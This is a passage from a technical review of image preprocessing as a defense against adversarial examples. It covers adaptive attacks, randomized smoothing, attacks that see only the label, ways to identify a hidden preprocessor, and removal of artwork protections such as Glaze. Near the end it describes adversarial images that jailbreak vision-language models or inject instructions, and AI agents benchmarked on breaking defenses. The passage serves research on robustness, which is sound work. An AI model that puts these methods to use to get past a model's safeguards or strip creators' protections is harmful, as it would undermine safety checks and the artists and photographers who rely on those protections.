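F(t(x)) = F(x) for every draw t and every image x

A classifier that is perfectly invariant to the preprocessing gives every image the same label with or without it. The preprocessing therefore doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images, but it also doesn't correct the wrong labels given to adversarial images. It can only help on images where the classifier is not invariant.

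The analysis uses a model in which each image is a single pixel with value x. For classes +1 and −1, x follows normal distributions with means +1 and −1, both with standard deviation 1. The best classifier answers with the sign of x. An attacker may shift x by ε. The defense adds a random number θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, so it shifts the images as well as adding noise. Retraining moves the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1 to allow for the shift, and a majority vote over many draws of θ cancels the remaining randomness.

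With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following values.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Correct images that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, old boundary | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, retrained, with vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues call the third column "robust accuracy" and compute it only over images that the system classified correctly before the attack. The random shift raises robust accuracy at first, but retraining removes about half the gain and the vote removes the rest. Gao and colleagues also prove that, in this model, protection always falls as invariance rises.

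The last column gives robust accuracy as usually defined, the share of all images that the system classifies correctly under attack. By that measure the defense never helps. It only makes the system misclassify many images before any attack, which raises the share of the remaining images that are still classified correctly under attack. This fits their summary that such defenses add prediction errors that then look like robustness.

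To test whether the one-pixel model's results held for photographs, the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on Imagenette and attacked it before and after, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a vote over 500 random draws. With a defense that applied up to six of BaRT's operations, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90 percent, but the attack's success rate also rose, to nearly 100 percent. The other defense added Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3 or more on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, targeted attacks almost never succeeded on the original network, but they succeeded far more often after the network was fine-tuned to handle the noise.

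The experiment covers only six operations, not the full barrage, and protection didn't vanish in every case. The tuned defense that kept 29.9 percent on CIFAR-10 had also been trained on processed images. But its clean accuracy was 81.1 percent, compared with 95.1 percent for an ordinary network, so it was far from invariant, and some protection is expected under the argument.

Gao and colleagues found that attacks often don't need to average over random draws, and this also held for Guo and colleagues' transformations. PGD with 1,000 small steps and one draw per step succeeded on 99 percent of images, using a thirtieth of the original attack's computation. Averaging helped against strong Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the targeted success rate was 40.3 percent with 100 steps of ten draws each and 34.8 percent with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

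### Adaptive in name

By 2020, almost everyone who proposed a defense also reported an adaptive attack on it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share was close to zero in 2017 and about a third in 2018. They picked 13 recent defenses from the main machine-learning conferences, most of which had been through such a test, and circumvented all of them. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. (The remaining group didn't reply.)

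Breaking these defenses required no new techniques. Evaluations usually went wrong by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defense without checking whether it suited the new one. BaRT's evaluation, for example, used both BPDA and EOT and still overestimated robustness.

One of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the robust sparse Fourier transform, resembles JPEG compression. It keeps only the largest DCT coefficients of an image, to stop attacks that change few pixels. Its designers had not tested it against an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues made the transform differentiable and ran the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack on the transform and classifier together. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with 15 for an undefended classifier.

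Another defense added noise to each image and rejected the image if its logits changed in an unusual way. Adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack are less stable under noise than clean images, and those from PGD are more stable, so the detector caught both. To evade it, Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits. They averaged over the noise during the search and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0 percent at a perturbation size of 8/255.

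They advise keeping attacks simple. The attacker should include every preprocessing step if possible, choose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, and add complications only when plain gradient descent fails. They also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Noise with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing avoids the dispute over attacks by proving a bound. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

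R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change that label. Here p₁ is the probability of the most common label under noise, p₂ is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the shifted cloud overlaps heavily with the original, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the two labels, and the formula gives the distance at which the labels would tie. The proof applies to any network, however clever the attacker is. The defender can only estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

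For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image, changes each value by about 0.4 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 8/255 at every value has an L2 norm of about 12. Gao and colleagues' successful attacks on the same kind of noise used perturbations far outside the certified radius, so they don't conflict with the certificate. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5.

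### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification also adds Gaussian noise, but then removes it in many small steps with a diffusion model. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the model regenerates the details. This extends the approach of PixelDefend and Defense-GAN with a much better generative model.

Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They reported about 71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Gao and colleagues cautioned the same year that DiffPure's robustness was hard to establish because the method was complex and needed a lot of computation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim attacked it with PGD, averaging over the noise, and measured about 47 percent robust accuracy. AutoAttack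 had overestimated the robustness of this randomized defense too, though by less than for the tuned barrage.

In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu traced part of purification's remaining measured robustness to flaws in the tests. Earlier attacks had computed wrong gradients through the long chain of denoising steps. Evaluations had also purified each adversarial image only once, whereas a real attacker could resubmit it until one of the random purifications failed. Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some protection, but they found perturbations that defeated the vote too. Purification has held up better than blurring or compression, but its measured robustness has kept falling as attacks have improved.

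### Many resolutions at once, and automated attacks

*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) returned to resizing. It gave a network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions and combined predictions from several of the network's layers. Attacks on the system produced perturbations that looked like the target class to a person, which many researchers would take as a sign of real robustness. Within months, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that the defense's randomness and its method of combining predictions masked the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques, they cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 percent to less than 15 percent for perturbations of up to 8/255.

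Each of these breaks took expert work, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Several of the same researchers later built *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) to test whether AI agents could do this work. The benchmark gives an agent the paper and code for a published defense and asks for adversarial images that defeat it. One agent broke 75 percent of a set of cleanly written practice defenses, but only 13 percent of those in researchers' own code, where much of the difficulty was getting a usable gradient from untidy programs. Those agents ran on models from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

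## Preprocessing when the attacker cannot adapt

An adaptive attack requires the defender to choose a preprocessor first, so that the attacker can compute a perturbation for it. Preprocessing works much better when the attacker must choose the perturbation first. Guo and colleagues, for instance, got their gray-box results against an attacker who didn't know the input would be processed.

Whoever moves first has to anticipate everything the other side might do, including methods that don't exist yet. Moving last still doesn't guarantee the defender success, because an attacker can prepare for several preprocessors at once, as Shin and Song did for three JPEG quality settings.

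### Attacks that see only the label

An attacker trying to get past an online image filter may only be able to submit images and see the labels it returns. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the boundary attack, argued that attacks using only the final label are harder to stop with simple defenses than attacks using gradients. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, found that ordinary resizing or compression considerably weakens these label-only attacks if the attacker doesn't know about the preprocessing.

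HopSkipJump, one of the attacks they tested, estimates a gradient from labels alone. At an image x near the decision boundary, the attacker tries B small random changes u₁, …, u_B and computes

ĝ = (1/B) · Σᵦ φ(x + αuᵦ) · uᵦ

Here α sets the size of the changes, and φ is +1 if the system mislabels the changed image and −1 if it doesn't. The average points toward the region of wrong labels. But if the system crops out the border of the image, the part of each random change that falls there doesn't affect the label. It only adds noise to the estimate and useless distortion to the finished perturbation.

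An attacker who knows that the system shrinks images to 224×224 pixels can submit images that are already that size. Resizing leaves them unchanged, so the attack runs as if there were no preprocessor. The attacker then needs the smallest change to the full-size image that gives the same result after shrinking:

δ = M⁺(z′ − z)

where M is the matrix that performs the resizing, M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, z is the shrunken original and z′ is the small adversarial image.

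This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG, whose outputs can take only certain values. Instead, the attacker runs each query through the preprocessor before submitting it. The defense's own preprocessing then alters the image little or not at all, so the attacker knows which change reached the network and can use it in the average. The attacker then backpropagates the estimate through a differentiable copy of the preprocessor, such as Shin and Song's version of JPEG.

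The table gives the mean L2 distortion that untargeted HopSkipJump needed against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
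| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression with a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Bilinear resizing made the unaware attack's perturbations seven times as large, and running the attack for longer didn't help. In tests with another attack, the distortion leveled off after about 10,000 queries, well above what an aware attacker achieved.

Some of this protection comes from using the L2 norm to measure the perturbation. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps about one pixel in 21, but the unaware attacker changes every pixel. Changing 21 times as many pixels by the same amount should increase the L2 norm by a factor of about √21, or 4.6, which nearly matches the increase from 3.6 to 16.5. The typical change per pixel value is about 2.4 levels out of 255 in both cases, so the larger norm doesn't mean a more visible perturbation. Bilinear resizing, which blends neighboring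 pixels, forces larger changes of about 3.7 levels.

When the attacker knew that JPEG was used, the system was easier to fool than the network alone. This may be because JPEG rounds frequency coefficients, so a small change that pushes one past a rounding boundary becomes larger. Sitawarin and colleagues write that their attacks that account for preprocessing work as well as attacks on the model alone. In the table, this holds for cropping, nearest-pixel resizing, rounding and JPEG, but not for the neural compressor, where the attacker recovered less than half of the lost effectiveness.

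### Identifying the preprocessor

To use these attacks, the attacker must first identify the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking. The attacker starts by searching for two images that differ by one level in one pixel but get different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Both images are so close to the decision boundary that almost any change reaching the network will alter at least one label.

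Suppose the attacker guesses that the system keeps only the central 224×224 pixels. The attacker changes the border of both images and submits them again. If the guess is right, the network receives the same input as before, and the labels can't change. If the system actually keeps 240×240 pixels, some of the changes reach the network and a label will probably flip. The attacker repeats the test with new changes until the labels are unlikely to have stayed the same by chance.

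They tried this on ImageNet classifiers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public models, using ten randomly chosen models per experiment. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70. Finding the resize took 632 queries when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 when the attacker considered just the sizes that several models use.

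Given these numbers, keeping standard preprocessing secret offers little protection. If an attack on one image takes about 10,000 queries, identifying the preprocessor adds at most a few percent to that total, and the attacker can reuse the result for every later image. Guo, Frank and Weinberger's low-frequency version of the boundary attack got past JPEG without identifying it.

The case for secrecy is stronger when the preprocessor is unusual, because an attacker who guesses and checks can only confirm a candidate they thought of. Randomness may also help. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier findings that a little random noise in the input hampers all the existing attacks of this type, and the noise would also make unchanged labels harder to interpret. Neither measure protects a system whose network and preprocessing become known, since an attacker could then use gradients.

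Resizing can itself create a vulnerability, because shrinking an image can reveal content that was hidden at full size. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most defenses against this kind of attack are ineffective once the attacker also targets the classifier.

### Perturbations that protect pictures

Since about 2020, artists and photographers have been able to add small adversarial perturbations to a picture before publishing it, so that a model will fail to recognize, edit or imitate it. Anyone who wants to use the picture anyway can then apply a preprocessor. Papers on the subject usually call this person the attacker, and the person who added the perturbation is now the defender.

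*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that users of Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter portraits to mislead face-recognition systems, have to move first. A user perturbs a photograph once, before posting it. After someone has downloaded the photograph, the perturbation has to fool every later model, including models trained to resist the tool that made it.

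PhotoGuard protects photographs from editing by Stable Diffusion, an image generator that first converts a picture into a compact internal code. In its simpler form, it uses PGD to solve

minimize over δ:  ‖E(x + δ) − z*‖₂²,  subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the model's encoder and z* is the code of a plain gray image. The model then treats the photograph as though it were gray, and the edited version loses its subject. A more expensive form of PhotoGuard aims the perturbation at the final edited image.

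In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) saved protected photographs as JPEGs and edited them with the same model that PhotoGuard had targeted. At quality 65, the dog in an edited photograph again looked like the original dog. The simpler protection stopped working between quality 95 and 85, and the more complex one between 85 and 75. People often compress images this mildly without meaning to remove a protection, for example when they take a screenshot.

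The evidence consists of a few example pictures, with no success rates. For comparison, Gaussian blurring, rotating and flipping the pictures did not restore editing. If the perturbation had worked mainly through high frequencies, a blur should have removed it. But a blur also destroys detail that the editing model needs, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion about frequencies.

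They acknowledge that a protector could include JPEG in the optimization, as Shin and Song did, but they think this doesn't solve the problem, because the protector has to commit to a perturbation and the other side can then try a different method. MetaCloak-JPEG has since included JPEG in the optimization for personal photographs.

### Style protection and a user study

Glaze and Mist are meant to stop people from training an image generator on an artist's work to produce new pictures in the same style. Both alter the artwork so that the generator's encoder represents it as having another style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested both tools along with Anti-DreamBooth, which is meant to prevent fake personalized images.

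The researchers took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with each tool. They then processed the protected pictures, trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them, and generated images for ten prompts. Five people recruited online compared each image with one from a model trained on the unprotected art. The success rate is the share of judgments in which the person preferred the image from the model trained on processed art, so 50 percent means that the protection made no difference.

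The best single method added random noise to each picture and then enlarged it with an AI upscaler. Its median success rate was above 40 percent for all three tools. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2 percent) and contemporary ones (43.5 percent), although the generator's training data probably included much less of the contemporary artists' work.

Glaze's developers had tested a similar method, JPEG compression followed by upscaling, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the JPEG artifacts. Because the upscaler had been trained on noisy images, they added noise instead of compressing the image, and the method worked against Glaze. Like many evaluations of classifier defenses, the earlier test was flawed because it measured only one poorly chosen attack.

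Glaze also did worse than expected without preprocessing. When Hönig and colleagues trained the generator with a standard public script instead of the developers' own, the judges preferred the image from Glazed art 30 percent of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the original evaluation implied at most 10 percent.

The judges were not artists. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Protection also varied a lot from artist to artist, and ten artists are too few to explain why. Artists cannot check in advance how well the tools will protect their work.

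### The developers' replies

Glaze's developers replied on its website, confirming that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of their tool and some effect on version 2.0. They objected that it often damages the picture, especially faces, textured art and high-contrast work, because the upscaler replaces much of the original with detail it generates. Removing more of the protection therefore also removes more of the style. The developers later added results from the researchers' own code, which produced better images than the developers' first reconstruction of the attack, and released version 2.1, which they describe as more resistant.

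The Glaze team had answered an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in much the same way. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code and reported several limitations. Hönig and colleagues quote their finding that IMPRESS had little effect for artists who weren't already well known to the model. The Glaze team's list of known attacks on its tool included only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling.

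The main disagreement is about whether an imperfect tool is worth having. The developers compare Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers eventually get around each version, and they expect artists to protect their images again as the tool improves. The comparison is fair for new work but weaker for old work, because an antivirus update protects the same computer, while a Glaze update doesn't protect copies that someone has already saved. Hönig and colleagues add that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have withheld.

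### Removal methods in 2025 and 2026

Protection tools that anyone can download are also weak because someone who wants to remove the perturbation can run the tool on their own pictures and study the results. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network on such examples to recognize and estimate the perturbation. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed then subtracts this estimate from the picture pixel by pixel. LightShed recognized 99.98 percent of images altered by Nightshade, a tool that corrupts what a model learns from a picture, with no false alarms on clean images. It also worked against Glaze.

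Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, ran a broader comparison covering six ways of protecting photographs from editing. They made 2,100 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model that all six perturbations targeted, and compared each with the same edit of the clean photograph. The table gives the similarity in decibels, where an increase of 3 decibels halves the squared error. EditorClean, their own method, adds noise and then has a large image generator of a different design redraw the picture.

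| Protection | Unprocessed, 16/255 | JPEG, 16/255 | EditorClean, 16/255 | Unprocessed, 8/255 | JPEG, 8/255 | EditorClean, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.5 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 19.4 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
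| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 17.3 | 19.1 | 19.4 |

Processing changes an edit even when the photograph has no protection. Unprotected photographs scored 22.2 decibels after JPEG and 19.6 after EditorClean, which are the baselines for the table. At the smaller budget, EditorClean brought every protected photograph to within about 0.2 decibels of its baseline. JPEG removed part of every protection, but scores stayed further below the JPEG baseline, especially for AdvDM. JPEG worked better at 8/255 than at 16/255, as expected from the arithmetic of rounding.

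For five of the six protections at 16/255, the edits were slightly worse after IMPRESS than with no processing. This supports the Glaze developers' doubts about IMPRESS.

Zhao and colleagues also taught a model the styles of three artists from pictures protected with a budget of 8/255, then used an automatic classifier to check the style of the generated images. JPEG compression raised the share of images in the right style from 0.7 to 90.3 percent for Mist and from 12.3 to 92.3 percent for PhotoGuard, but only to about 65 percent for AdvDM and SDS. With unprotected pictures, the share was 99.7 percent. Hönig and colleagues consider such automatic measures unreliable for judging style, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

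Someone copying a protected picture may not need to preprocess it. Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five current editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, and report that all five edited them about as well as clean ones. The perturbations had been made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and didn't transfer. The evidence is a set of example pictures, not a measured success rate, but it illustrates how a copier, acting after the picture is protected, can choose a system the perturbation wasn't made for.

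### "Unlearnable" training images

Some people try to make pictures useless for training a classifier by adding a perturbation that is easier to learn than the pictures' content. The network learns the perturbation and fails on ordinary photographs. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 of these methods and found all of them vulnerable to simple compression of the training images, using JPEG or conversion to grayscale. The methods' designers had generally believed that no practical countermeasure existed.

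*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes how protectors can respond to compression by spreading the perturbation over all frequencies, so that discarding one part of the spectrum doesn't remove it. Networks trained on these images did little better than random guessing at a wide range of JPEG qualities, even after a low-pass filter. JPEG therefore doesn't defeat every protection. But the protector had prepared for compression, and the test didn't cover someone who sees the finished images and then looks for a method that works on them.

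### Vision-language models

The same preprocessors have had large effects on adversarial images made for vision-language models. An attacker can perturb an image so that the model follows a harmful request it would normally refuse, or carries out an instruction the user never gave.

*Seeing No Evil* (2026) describes an attack of the first kind, which draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions. In a static test, the researchers transformed the finished images before giving them to the model, Qwen-VL.

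| Transformation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 9% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5 | 3% |
| Shrinking to 90 percent and enlarging again | 10% |
| Cropping to 90 percent | 7% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 91% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 19% |

JPEG compression at quality 90 is barely visible and worked as well as quality 50. The margins of error match a sample of about 100 requests, so the differences between 3 and 10 percent are weak evidence about which transformation is best. Weak random noise had no effect, as Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial directions would predict. The sharp drop under such mild changes resembles the fragility that Athalye found in ordinary adversarial examples before making robust ones.

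*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) covers the second kind of attack. It optimized perturbations on one model and tested them on five after JPEG compression. This also appears to be a static test.

| Images | Success after JPEG, perturbations made on MiniGPT4-Vicuna | Success after JPEG, perturbations made on InstructBLIP |
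|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 4–8% | 2–4% |
| ImageNet | 10–22% | 3–9% |
| TextVQA | 12–36% | 10–33% |

Across the five models, the attack rarely succeeded after JPEG compression on MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes, but up to a third of attempts still worked on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the picture. A defender who tested JPEG only on everyday scenes would overestimate how well it works.

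These figures are relevant to images made before an operator adds the preprocessor. They are much less informative about images made afterward, because an attacker can include JPEG or resizing in the optimization, as when attacking a classifier. The low-frequency attacks in *Same Answer, Different Representations* also suggest that perturbations that survive blurring are not hard to find for these models.
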